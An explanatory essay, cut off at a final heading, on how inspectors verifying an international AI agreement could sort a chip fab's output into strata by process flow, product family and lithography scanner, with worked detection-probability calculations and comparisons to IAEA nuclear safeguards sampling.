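# Dividing a chip fab's declared output into strata for inspection sampling

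## What inspectors would check in a chip fab, and why they would sort its output first

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 12 inches (300 millimetres) across. Only a few fabs make AI accelerators, the chips built mainly for training or running large AI models. Researchers who study possible international agreements on AI have therefore proposed that inspectors visit these fabs, find out how many accelerators they make, and trace the chips to their owners. No treaty in force provides for such visits.

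Inspectors could closely examine only a small part of a large fab's output. A standard statistical method for this situation is stratified sampling, which divides the whole into groups of similar items and draws a separate random sample from each. Nuclear inspectors already sort material this way before they sample it. In a fab, inspectors would have to decide which groups to use and how many inspections to give each one.

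### One lot on its way through a fab

Wafers move through a fab in lots, which are batches of usually up to 25 wafers that go from machine to machine together. When a customer orders phone processors, for example, the fab gives a lot of blank wafers a number, a product name and a process flow, which is the ordered list of manufacturing steps. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from a vendor of inspection software, puts the total for an advanced logic chip at more than 1,000 steps.

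Most of those steps belong to a cycle that repeats for each layer of the chip. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then exposes the resist to light using a patterned plate called a mask, and other machines etch the pattern into the film and clean the wafer for the next layer. The mask set, meaning all the plates for one design, determines which chip the fab produces. The machines are mostly not specific to one product. At each step, the fab sends the lot to any free machine in the right tool group, a set of interchangeable machines for the same step, such as a fab's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners.

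At the end of the process flow, each wafer carries a grid of finished chips. Each chip is called a die until a packaging plant cuts it out and mounts it in a protective package. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 5 nm or 28 nm class, and usually covers several related process flows.

Phone processors and AI accelerators can be made on the same process node. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), lists its 5 nm technology for premium smartphones as well as for AI accelerators, PC processors and networking chips. Two lots made on that node can go through much the same tools in much the same order and differ mainly in their mask sets.

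That makes possible the violation that matters here, in which the operator of a declared fab (one that inspectors know about and visit) makes AI accelerators and records them as something else. If the operator declares a lot as phone processors but it holds accelerators, the lot is mislabelled. An operator could also cheat by stealing accelerators after declaring them, or by building a secret fab. The secret fab looks the least promising. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a covert fab today, because such a plant is too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to hold for some years. A declared fab already has the machines, staff and flow of wafers, and there is an innocent explanation for all of them.

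TSMC's figures for 2025 give an idea of how much cover there is. The company made 12,682 products with 305 technologies for 534 customers, and its annual capacity exceeded 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers (a unit that converts smaller wafers into 12-inch ones by area). At 25 wafers to a lot, that capacity comes to about 680,000 lots a year, or about 54 lots for the average product. These figures cover TSMC's plants in Taiwan, China, Japan and the United States, so inspectors at any one of them would face a fraction of the total. TSMC's annual report lists four large 12-inch fabs in Taiwan, while *Company Profile* lists six, so an inspection agreement would need its own definition of a fab. Even a single site may have varied output. At Kumamoto in Japan, TSMC plans to offer processes from 40 nm down to 3 nm, for cars, factories, consumer electronics and high-performance computing.

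### What researchers have proposed for fabs

The early proposals focused on counting accelerators and then tracking them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip. Governments would monitor the production lines at high-end fabs to learn the world total, secure the wafers on their way to cutting and packaging, and make the most recent holder responsible for any that went missing. He thought the counting might be relatively straightforward, since fewer than two dozen facilities could then make chips at 14 nm or below. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, listed measures for cutting-edge fabs that ranged from accountancy reports to monitored gates. Shavit's plan includes random sampling, but inspectors would draw the sample from the chips in the directory, which would omit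 any accelerator that left the fab declared as a phone processor.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most complete draft treaty, has the same gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, published it in 2025. Article VI would have a technical body track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it is installed in a declared data centre. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. Member states could trade advanced non-AI chips among themselves without restriction, so an operator who can get a production lot classified as non-AI removes it from the tracking system.

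MIRI's researchers are optimistic that inspectors could tell AI chips from smartphone chips, even though some of the same processes make both. They write that current accelerators are easy to distinguish by their large capacity of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. They also concede that a chip's function is hard to determine from its outward characteristics, and they leave the definitions and monitoring methods to an annex. The two statements are compatible, but the second matters more inside a fab, because high-bandwidth memory comes from other factories and joins the processor at packaging. An inspector who opens a lot in the fab sees bare wafers and has to recognise an accelerator from its circuit layout.

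Two large reports from 2025 deal mostly with what happens after chips leave the fab. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, chiefly covers rules on what data centres compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. One of its mechanisms is a check on the location and owner of randomly sampled AI chips from manufacture to destruction, which again begins with chips that someone has already recorded as AI chips. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the change needs several sign-offs and leaves a paper trail. This makes mislabelling harder to hide, though an operator that cheats with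 the approval of its management or government could presumably get the sign-offs.

Other proposals come closer to having inspectors open a lot and examine the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending inspectors into fabs to determine how many chips they make and what kind. Inspectors could use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to set an upper bound on output, and could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to see whether they contain agreed control mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds inventory audits, as well as tests on a small number of randomly selected chips to confirm that they match an approved design. Neither proposal includes a rule for choosing the sample, and both use the sample to check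 the features of chips that the fab has declared.

No published proposal appears to specify how inspectors should divide a fab's output into groups, or how many lots they should take from each. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found fab inspections in three and production tracking in six. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that foundries report on the designs they receive and that independent laboratories take finished chips apart to infer their performance. AMC Insights (2026) proposed a new inspection body that would make routine visits to "top-tier facilities" and follow up anomalies in semiconductor export data, among other things. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a principle for dividing inspection effort. It argues for tiers of assurance, with most attention to the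 products and workflows where a successful attack would do the most damage. However, it addresses tampering with chips that a customer wants to trust, which is a different problem from finding chips that the operator wants to hide.

### The chance that a sample misses everything

A stratum (plural strata) is one of the non-overlapping groups into which inspectors sort the declared output. The sampling fraction of a stratum is the share of its lots that they inspect. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors sample at least one mislabelled lot and recognise it, given that the operator has hidden a certain amount. The amount matters because a sample that would almost surely expose at least one of a hundred hidden lots may well miss the lot if only one is hidden.

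Start with a fab whose output nobody has sorted. It declares N lots, of which r are mislabelled, and inspectors choose n lots at random. Assume for now that an inspector who opens a mislabelled lot always recognises it. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n lots out of N, all equally likely. The choices that miss every mislabelled lot are those that take all n from the N − r honest ones, and there are C(N − r, n) of these. So:

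chance of missing everything = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Suppose two of ten lots are mislabelled and inspectors open three at random. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose the three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them include neither mislabelled lot. The chance of missing both is therefore 56/120, or 47%, and the detection probability is 53%. Drawing the lots one at a time gives the same result, since the chance that all three are correctly labelled is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%.

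In a fab with many lots, if f is the sampling fraction n/N, each mislabelled lot escapes inspection with a probability of about 1 − f, and all r mislabelled lots escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^r. The chance of detection therefore depends on the fraction inspected and the number of mislabelled lots, and almost not at all on the size of the fab. If ten of 1,000 lots are mislabelled, inspecting 100 lots gives a detection probability of 65%, and reaching 95% takes about 260. If only one lot is mislabelled, the detection probability equals the sampling fraction, and inspectors who want 95% have to open 950 lots. An inspection plan therefore has to begin with a goal quantity, the total hidden production that inspectors must be likely to catch.

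The 65% figure is optimistic because it depends on inspectors recognising every accelerator lot they examine. If they fail to recognise one in five of those lots, it falls to about 57%.

### What sorting adds

Suppose the inspectors now sort the same 1,000 lots into two strata, 200 from a leading-edge line and 800 from older lines. The operator has again mislabelled ten lots, and the inspectors can again inspect 100. The table gives the exact detection probability for three plans, depending on where the ten lots are.

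| Plan | Leading-edge lots inspected (of 200) | Older lots inspected (of 800) | Detection if all ten are leading-edge | Detection if all ten are older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | about 20, by chance | about 80, by chance | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Sorted, equal fractions | 20 | 80 | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| Sorted, unequal fractions | 60 | 40 | 97.4% | 40.3% |

Sorting the lots but inspecting an equal fraction of each stratum raises the chance of catching at least one hidden lot by less than one percentage point. Sorting does guarantee 20 leading-edge lots in the sample, whereas an unsorted sample might contain only 13. But each hidden lot still has a one-in-ten chance of inspection whichever stratum it is in, so the chance that all ten escape hardly changes. Splitting the ten lots between the strata makes no real difference either.

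The third plan lets inspectors raise the chance of detection where they expect the accelerators to be, because they sample the two strata at separate fractions, f₁ and f₂. If r₁ and r₂ lots are hidden in the two strata, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − f₁)^r₁ × (1 − f₂)^r₂. If inspectors sample 30% of the leading-edge lots and ten are hidden there, they have about a 97% chance of catching at least one.

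In exchange, the detection probability on the older lines drops from 65% to 40%. An operator who knew the plan and could hide accelerators equally well in either stratum would pick the older lines, and the inspectors would have done better not to sort. Sampling different fractions of the strata makes sense only if the inspectors know of a relevant difference between them. Perhaps the older lines cannot make a useful accelerator, or can make only a much weaker one. In the second case, the operator would have to hide many more lots to get the same computing power, and each lot would add to the risk of being caught. The gain from sorting therefore comes from knowledge about fabs rather than from the sampling formula, and a wrong guess about where accelerators can be made can lower the chance of detection.

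### How much did the fab make, and did it hide anything?

Inspectors might visit a fab to check that it has produced no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it has manufactured only authorised designs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives both as examples. MIRI's draft treaty would need both checks, because it allows for annual limits on AI chip production and requires every AI chip to be tracked.

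Inspectors enforcing a limit on production need to estimate a total, such as the number of accelerator lots made in a year, with a margin of error. Tracking requires detection, which means a high chance of finding at least one false label if there are enough of them to matter. The same hundred inspections can work well for one purpose and hardly at all for the other.

Suppose an agreement allows the fab 300 accelerator lots a year. The fab makes 1,000 lots and declares exactly 300 of them as accelerators, but another ten, recorded as phone processors, are also accelerators. Inspectors open 100 random lots, count the accelerators and multiply by ten. On average this gives the right answer, 310, but the standard error is about 44 lots, so an estimate anywhere between 225 and 395 would be unremarkable. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to reveal an excess of ten. If the inspectors instead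 compare each lot they open with its label, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one that doesn't match, which is enough to show that the declaration is wrong.

If all 100 inspected lots match their labels, the fab may still have mislabelled others, but a fab with 29 or more mislabelled lots would pass such an inspection less than 5% of the time. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much computing power 28 lots of accelerators could provide.

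The best way to sort the lots also depends on whether inspectors want to estimate a total or detect hidden chips. For an estimate, the lots in each stratum should be nearly alike, because inspecting a few then reveals a lot about the rest. If the operator declares every lot in a stratum to be phone processors, and the labels are true, that stratum adds no uncertainty to the count of accelerators. An inspector who cares only about the total could reasonably skip it, but an operator with accelerators to hide would put them there.

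## Product families and process flows as strata

A fab's operator labels every lot. If inspectors sort lots by label and open some kinds less often than others, the operator can mislabel a lot containing hidden accelerators to make inspectors less likely to open it. Inspectors could sort by product family, which is a group of designs with the same declared use, such as phone processors, or by process flow. An operator could falsify either label, but the process flow determines which transistors and wiring a wafer physically has, and inspectors can check those without knowing the design.

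### What makes a good stratum

Every lot must belong to exactly one stratum. If a lot appears in two strata, it has two chances of being inspected, which makes the sampling calculation wrong. An operator could hide accelerators in a lot that was left out of every stratum, because inspectors would never select it. The lots in a stratum should also have a similar value per lot, meaning the amount of useful AI computing power a cheating operator could get from one lot relative to a leading-edge lot, and inspectors should be able to test them all in the same way. Inspectors also need a way to check that each lot belongs in the stratum where the operator put it.

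Nuclear inspectors sort material on similar principles. *Stratified Variables Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2009) lists accessibility, purity, similarity of content and the available measurement techniques among the relevant characteristics. According to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors group items that are physically and chemically alike, ideally keeping large items apart from small ones and uniform material apart from uneven material. They then draw up a separate sampling plan for each stratum.

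An example in the same paper shows why the amount of material matters. A large uranium enrichment plant has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 600 of natural uranium and 500 of enriched uranium. The operator could obtain one significant quantity, the IAEA's goal quantity, by diverting and enriching 20,000 kg of depleted uranium. Each depleted cylinder holds 5,333 kg, so the operator would have to tamper with at least four, but two would be enough if they held natural or enriched uranium. Inspectors who sort the cylinders into these three strata know the smallest number of bad cylinders to look for in each. If they put depleted and enriched cylinders in the same stratum, they would have to plan for as few as two bad cylinders in all of it.

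The same approach works for wafers, measured in computing power instead of kilograms. If the lots in a stratum have about the same computing power, inspectors can convert the goal quantity into a number of lots and calculate the chance that a sample misses all of them. Wafers can also be grouped by testing method, because recognising a circuit on a finished wafer requires different equipment from confirming that a test wafer is blank.

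A cylinder of uranium already has its contents when the operator declares it, and inspectors can weigh it. A wafer lot, however, starts as blank silicon, and for the first part of its route nothing on it could show whether it will become accelerators or phone processors.

A nuclear operator can also take a little material from many cylinders and hope each shortfall is too small to measure. The nearest equivalent in a fab would be to put a few accelerator wafers into each of many lots. Suppose inspectors open 100 of 1,000 lots and examine one wafer from each. If the operator has filled ten lots with 250 accelerator wafers, the inspectors have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the operator has instead put five into each of 50 lots, the chance is about 64%. Spreading the wafers means inspectors open more of the affected lots but are less likely to pick an accelerator wafer from each,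 and the two effects almost cancel. The lot is therefore a reasonable unit to sample even if the operator mixes wafers within it.

### How a mask set makes one product out of a shared flow

A foundry gives each customer a process design kit, which is files containing the rules of a process flow, such as how close together two wires may run. The customer's engineers lay out the chip following those rules and send the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. A mask shop then makes the mask set from the layout. The masks determine where each transistor and wire goes, and the process flow determines the materials and temperatures.

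Any number of customers can design chips to the same rules, so a phone processor and an accelerator can share a process flow. In 2025, TSMC used 305 technologies and made an average of about 42 products with each. A technology in this count is roughly a process flow, although customers may choose different options within it.

The mask set is the best evidence of which product a lot contains. Inspectors could use scanner records to check that the fab used the plates registered for the declared product, or they could compare the pattern on a wafer with the customer's submitted layout. The second check works even if the records are false, provided that the layout is genuine and inspectors understand what it does. A simple image comparison would not catch a false declaration submitted with a matching false layout.

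Inspectors would need to compare more than one small patch of the chip. TSMC and its partners offer a library of around 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks and related items, so two very different chips may contain the same memory array or interface. Comparing one layer may not be enough either, because designers sometimes correct a chip by changing only the masks for its wiring, which can leave two versions of a product with identical transistors. Turning a phone processor into a good accelerator would take much larger changes, including to the transistor layers, because arithmetic circuits fill much of an accelerator's area and a phone processor has far fewer of them.

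Die size is a quicker clue, since the lines between dies are easy to see on a finished wafer and many accelerators have very large dies. However, designers can also build an accelerator from several smaller dies joined during packaging, so a wafer of small dies could still be meant for accelerators.

A product family is only the operator's claim about what it printed until someone checks the masks or the pattern. The industry's families are also too broad for inspectors. TSMC's high-performance computing category includes PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations as well as AI accelerators. Its smartphone category covers very different process flows, from the 2 nm generation to a low-power 22 nm process. A stratum of "smartphone chips" would therefore mix lots that could have been leading accelerators with lots that could not.

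### Which features of a flow matter for accelerators

The process node matters most because a newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation, so a wafer can provide more computing power. But node names are only a rough guide to the process flow. TSMC counts its 4 nm variants as part of the 5 nm generation, and heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* also places Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators in that generation.

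Transistor type is a coarser feature but easier to verify. TSMC's 28 nm and 22 nm logic processes use flat (planar) transistors. Its processes from 16 nm down to 3 nm use FinFETs, in which current runs through a raised fin of silicon. At 2 nm the company changed to nanosheets, thin layers of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. Its upcoming A16 process adds power lines on the back of the wafer. An inspector with an electron microscope could distinguish these structures in a cross-section, and an operator could not switch a wafer lot from one to another partway through production. N5P and N4P, both in the 5 nm generation, would be much harder to tell apart, which is a reason to put such similar processes in the same stratum.

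The number of metal layers, the levels of wiring above the transistors, varies within a node. Large processors need many of them to carry signals and power across the chip. Inspectors could treat a wafer lot with very few metal layers as a poor candidate for an accelerator, but a high count is only weak evidence of one, since advanced phone processors also need many. Having many layers printed with extreme-ultraviolet light indicates an advanced flow, but having none does not rule out accelerators, because fabs can make 7 nm-class chips by exposing the same layer several times on older scanners.

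Some wafers also have features for die stacking or advanced packaging. TSMC's CoWoS packaging places several processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and its SoIC process bonds one die on top of another. These dies need finely spaced contacts, and some need vertical connections through the silicon. If inspectors found these features on a lot declared as phone processors, they would have good reason to look closer. They would learn less from not finding them, because another plant can add the contacts after the wafers leave the fab. Phone processors may also sit under memory chips, as in TSMC's InFO packages, so preparation for added memory isn't suspicious in itself.

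Inspectors could use these features to combine TSMC's many flows into a few strata, as in the table below. The wafer revenue shares give a first estimate of each stratum's size. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures come from a TSMC results release (2026). The third-quarter figures come from a Taiwanese news report on the company's results by 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. The last row is the remainder.

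| Main stratum | Transistors | Examples of TSMC flows | 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm class | Nanosheet | N2, N2P | not listed | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm class | FinFET | N3, N3E, N3P, N3X, N3C, N3A | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm class | FinFET | N5, N5P, N4, N4P, N4X, N4C, N5A | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm class | FinFET | N7, N7+, N6 | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| Older and specialty | FinFET or planar | 16 nm, 28 nm, 40 nm, power chips, image sensors | 26% | 23% | 21% |

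A car or radio label on an advanced lot should not be enough to move it to the bottom row of the table. TSMC based N3A, its process for cars, on N3E, which it supplies for phones and HPC. It also builds its radio-frequency technologies on established logic processes.

Revenue shares are a poor guide to how many lots each stratum contains, because a wafer from an advanced process sells for far more than one from an older process. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an estimate that TSMC started 150,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process in the first half of 2026. That is 1.8 million a year, or about 11% of the company's 2025 capacity of just over 17 million wafers, yet 3 nm brought in 25% of revenue in the first quarter and 30% in the second. The comparison is rough because it uses 2026 production and 2025 capacity, some of which may have been idle. Even so, the older flows must make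 up a larger share of wafers than of revenue, and inspectors who sampled every stratum in proportion to its lots would spend many of their visits on those flows. To sample this way, they would need wafer counts by flow, which a fab has but TSMC does not publish.

The strata change quickly. The 5 nm class fell from 36% of wafer revenue in 2025 to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, and TSMC has said it converts 5 nm capacity to support 3 nm production where necessary. Inspectors therefore could not define the strata once and keep the same lot counts for years.

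A fab could hide accelerators among the many other products in the advanced strata. The 3 nm and 5 nm classes together brought in 60% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, while the company said AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its total revenue. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but most of the advanced wafers TSMC sold were evidently for other products.

### A phone lot and an accelerator lot on the same flow

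Suppose a fab makes 200 lots on one 5 nm-class flow and declares 60 of them as accelerators and 140 as phone processors. Ten of the lots declared as phone processors hold accelerators. Inspectors can open 40 lots, and they recognise any accelerator they see.

If inspectors regard accelerators as the sensitive product and open 30 lots from that family and 10 from the phone family, they have a 54% chance of finding a mislabelled lot. If they ignore the product labels and draw all 40 at random from the flow, the chance is 90%, and the operator's choice of label no longer affects how likely they are to open the lot.

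Inspectors can do better still by skipping the 60 lots declared as accelerators, since those cannot be accelerators hidden under another name. If they open 40 of the 140 phone lots, the chance of detection rises to 97%. They may still want to open some declared accelerator lots for other reasons, such as confirming that the design is authorised.

Product family is useful once inspectors have sorted the lots by process flow. If they had sorted by product alone, the phone family would also have included lots from 22 nm and 28 nm lines, and many of the 40 inspections would have gone to wafers that could not have held a comparable accelerator.

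### Shuttles, test wafers, scrap and unfinished lots

A shuttle is a production run in which several customers' designs share one mask set, so each customer pays only part of the mask cost. TSMC runs a shuttle program for universities and extended it to 7 nm technology in 2025. A shuttle lot can belong to several product families, which breaks the rule that every lot goes in exactly one stratum. But it has only one process flow, so inspectors can place it by flow and give shuttles their own subdivision.

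Shuttle lots, whose wafers carry several designs in a repeating pattern, are normally small batches of prototypes, but an operator could run one in volume. If an accelerator took up a quarter of the pattern, a full shuttle lot would yield about a quarter as many accelerators as a lot that carried only accelerators. An inspector would have to examine every design in the pattern, because a check on one could miss the accelerator next to it.

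Fabs also start lots that they do not intend to sell. Engineers use some of these to test process changes or find faults in a new product, and these engineering lots often carry the full pattern of a real chip. Their flow may differ from the standard one at a few steps, but inspectors should still put them in the stratum of the nearest standard flow, because a small experiment with one film does not stop a chip from working. If engineering lots were exempt, an operator could easily hide production by labeling it as engineering.

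Monitor wafers carry no product. Technicians run them through a machine to measure the thickness of a film or count stray particles, and most have no circuit pattern. They can form their own stratum with a simple test, because any complete circuit on a declared monitor wafer is a violation. The test is quick enough for inspectors to check many of them.

Scrapped lots should stay in the stratum of the flow they were on, and the fab should keep the wafers until inspectors have had a chance to select them. A fab discards lots when a machine damages them or a measurement falls outside its limits, but a damaged wafer may still hold many working dies. If inspectors sampled only shipped lots, an operator could remove accelerator lots from the population by recording them as scrap. The agreement would have to cover the cost of storing the wafers and set rules for destroying them.

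Many lots are part-finished on the day of an inspection. TSMC reported 74 days of inventory at the end of 2025. If a lot spends about that long in production, a fab that finishes 1,000 lots a year has about 200 in progress at a time. Inspectors who sample only finished lots could miss accelerators that the operator holds back until the inspection is over. If they sample from all lots, they will sometimes open one whose wafers don't yet have any recognisable features.

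A fixed counting point would solve most of this. Every lot could enter the sampling list when it passes an agreed step, such as completion of its first metal layer. By then the transistors are in place, so inspectors can compare the pattern with the declared design, and the operator can no longer turn the lot into a different product. A lot that the operator delays would still enter the list, but later. If the fab splits a lot or merges two, the new lots would have to stay linked to the old lot numbers so that every wafer remains in one stratum.

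Lots scrapped before the counting point would need a separate record of their destruction. They have no working circuits yet, but an operator could return the wafers to production under a new lot number.

### Process flow first, then product family

Process flow is a better main variable than product family because it is harder for an operator to misreport. An operator can move a lot to another product family by changing a name, but moving it to another main flow stratum requires falsifying the record of how the fab made it, and an inspector who opens the lot can find the wrong kind of transistor. Flow is also the better guide to value per lot, because it limits how good an accelerator the wafers could have become.

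A serious objection to stratifying by process flow is that product family may better predict how easily an operator could hide a substitution, which can differ greatly between two lots on the same flow. A server processor can have a large die, a dense power grid and advanced packaging, much like an accelerator. If an operator declared accelerators as server processors, inspectors and packaging plant staff might take longer to notice. They would probably notice sooner if the accelerators were declared as phone processors, which usually have smaller dies and go to different packaging lines, and the phone maker would be expecting a certain number of processors.

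Sorting by flow alone could conceal a large difference in detection probability between product families. Suppose a flow has 100 lots declared as phone processors and 100 as server processors, and inspectors open 20 of each. They recognise every accelerator lot they open among the phone processors, but only half of those they open among the server processors. If ten accelerator lots are hidden among the phone processors, the detection probability is about 90%. If the ten are among the server processors, it is about 66%. Inspectors who sorted only by flow would not know that they needed a better test or a larger sample for the server lots.

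That is a good argument for recording product family, but only as a subdivision of the flow. Inspectors could divide each advanced stratum into perhaps four or five groups by how closely the declared product resembles an accelerator. A separate stratum for every product would be too fine, because TSMC's products averaged only about 54 lots each in 2025, and a hundred inspections would leave most of them unsampled.

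Very small strata could also go uninspected if fab inspectors planned the way nuclear inspectors do. Bevill and colleagues explain that nuclear inspectors normally plan the inspection of each stratum to detect the diversion of a whole significant quantity from that stratum alone. An operator may instead combine smaller amounts from several strata. In their enrichment example, the operator's best strategy is to take about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted cylinders and the rest from the enriched ones, which leaves inspectors with an 11% chance of detection. If every product in a fab were its own stratum and the goal quantity were 100 lots, a plan that considered each product separately would require no inspections of a product with 54 lots, because it could not hold the whole goal quantity. An operator could still hide 50 lots in each of two such products.

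Even with a handful of subdivisions, the operator chooses the product label. Inspectors can open a larger fraction of the server processors because accelerators are easier to hide there, but they also need a minimum sampling fraction for every other product on an advanced flow, so that the operator can't avoid sampling by choosing a different label.

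## Lithography tool groups as strata

Lithography scanner records are more useful for checking other strata than for defining new ones. Inspectors might prefer to sort lots by the scanners that printed them, because an operator can change a product name in a database but cannot print a chip without running the wafers through scanners. However, each lot goes through scanners dozens of times and keeps returning to the same tool groups, so scanners do not divide lots the way process flows do.

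### Why scanners attract inspectors

Scanners are among the most expensive machines in a fab, and very few companies can build the advanced ones. Governments already watch who buys them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC widely uses two models, ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E, on its 7 nm lines, and that China has no domestic equivalent for volume manufacturing. Both are immersion scanners, which shine deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water. The newest fabs also have EUV scanners, which can print finer lines in one exposure. A fab needs immersion or EUV scanners to make competitive accelerators in volume.

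Fabs also record which machines processed each lot, because engineers need this history to trace defects. Inspectors could use these records to list every lot that went through a given scanner.

An immersion scanner is only weak evidence of advanced production. BIS (2024), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, moved some less advanced deep-ultraviolet scanners into a looser category because fabs have established uses for them in older processes. Older scanners can also make advanced chips through repeated exposures, known in the same rule as multipatterning. According to *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng says Chinese logic chips perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels, despite the country's restricted access to EUV. Inspectors who treated only EUV scanners as sensitive would overlook a line that made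 such chips without them.

### A simulated fab with 207 scanners

Production engineers often test scheduling ideas on simulated fabs. One of the simplest, MiniFab, has five machines in three stations. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) describes its route, in which a wafer goes through six steps and visits each station twice. Engineers call this a re-entrant flow. If inspectors made each station a stratum, every finished lot would belong to all three.

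*A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes a model closer to the size of a modern fab, the first part of a testbed named SMT2020. The model has 1,054 machines in 105 tool groups, including 207 lithography tools in 11 groups. It makes two products, one with 632 steps and 44 mask layers and the other with 374 steps and 30 mask layers. A new regular lot starts about every 51 minutes.

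A lot with 44 mask layers would visit each of the 11 lithography groups four times if it used them all equally. The groups average about 19 scanners each, and the lot usually goes to whichever scanner is free, so two lots of the same product are unlikely to follow the same path. The longer route takes about 29 days in an empty fab, but at full capacity the typical lot needs 2.63 times as long, or about 75 days.

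Hassoun and colleagues deliberately made lithography the bottleneck in their model fab. Its seven busiest tool groups are all scanners, in use more than 93% of the time. If a real fab is this busy, an operator who runs extra lots in secret has to delay declared ones. Mislabelling lots needs little or no extra scanner time, which is one more reason to expect it.

SMT2020 is a better guide to a fab's machines than to its products. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) uses a more varied version of the model, with 1,314 machines, but even that version has only ten products. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) compares SMT2020 with an industry dataset that also has more than 1,000 machines but over ten times as many products.

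### Lots that have to return to the same scanner

Fabs cannot always send a lot to whichever scanner is free, because each layer has to line up with the ones beneath it and two scanners of the same model place a pattern in slightly different positions. If the same scanner prints all the critical layers, its errors tend to repeat and the layers line up better. Fabs therefore use tool dedication, in which the scanner that prints a lot's first critical layer must also print certain later ones.

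SMT2020 dedicates each lot to one scanner within each of three sets of lithography steps, which run on three types of scanner. Inspectors can therefore divide the lots in each set by scanner without overlap, which they cannot do with the other tools in the path.

### Three ways to use the scanner history

Inspectors could sort lots by the scanner group that printed one agreed layer. They might choose the first metal layer, which could also be where lots enter the sampling list. Each lot that has reached that layer then belongs to exactly one stratum, and the evidence for its assignment includes the scanner's history as well as the operator's label. This works only if advanced and older process flows print the layer on different scanners. In a fab without EUV, scanner type may not separate the flows, and inspectors would do better to count each lot's passes through the immersion group, since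 multipatterning adds exposures.

Stratifying by lithography tool group would mostly reproduce the strata that inspectors already have, because the process flow specifies which scanner group prints each layer. The tool groups are still a valuable check on how lots are assigned to those strata. If the operator declares a lot as 28 nm and its history includes an EUV scanner, either the history is wrong or the lot is in the wrong stratum.

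Inspectors could also keep process-flow strata and subdivide them by tool path, using the dedicated scanner that printed each lot. Suppose a flow has 140 lots declared as phone processors, 20 from each of seven dedicated scanners, and inspectors can open 14. Ten of the lots actually hold accelerators. If the operator ran all ten on one scanner, perhaps so that fewer staff would handle the masks, a random sample of 14 lots has a 66% chance of including at least one of them. Randomly choosing two lots from each scanner raises that to 76%. If the operator spread the ten lots evenly across the scanners, the chance is about 66% with either plan.

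Subdividing by scanner therefore has almost no downside in this example and helps if the operator has concentrated the hidden lots. It would work poorly in a group of 19 scanners, because 14 inspections could not reach them all. Inspectors would have to combine scanners into a few blocks, and would have no reason to sample one block more heavily than another unless they knew something about it, such as a gap in its records.

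The third approach keeps the strata unchanged and sets a minimum number of sampled lots for each scanner. Inspectors draw their random sample, check which scanners printed those lots, and list any scanner that falls below the minimum. They then draw extra lots at random from those printed by each listed scanner. The same rule can apply to every tool group in the fab, even though each lot visits many of them.

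Random sampling already provides most of this coverage. In a group of 19 scanners where each lot makes four visits, each time to any free machine, 20 random lots have only about a 1% chance of missing a particular scanner. If dedication sends each lot back to the same scanner all four times, the chance rises to 34%, and on average about six of the 19 scanners would have no lot in the sample. A coverage rule is therefore most useful for dedicated scanners.

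Stratifying by tool group also helps with machines that hardly run. In SMT2020, each of the ten least-used tool groups has two machines where one would be enough, in case one breaks down. A random sample of lots can easily include none that ran on the spare.

Minimum coverage looks like the best general rule of the three, because inspectors can add it to any other plan and the extra lots can only raise the chance of detection. An inspector who also wants to estimate a total would have to correct for the extra lots, since lots from rarely used scanners had a higher chance of selection.

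### How fabs keep machines from running unchecked

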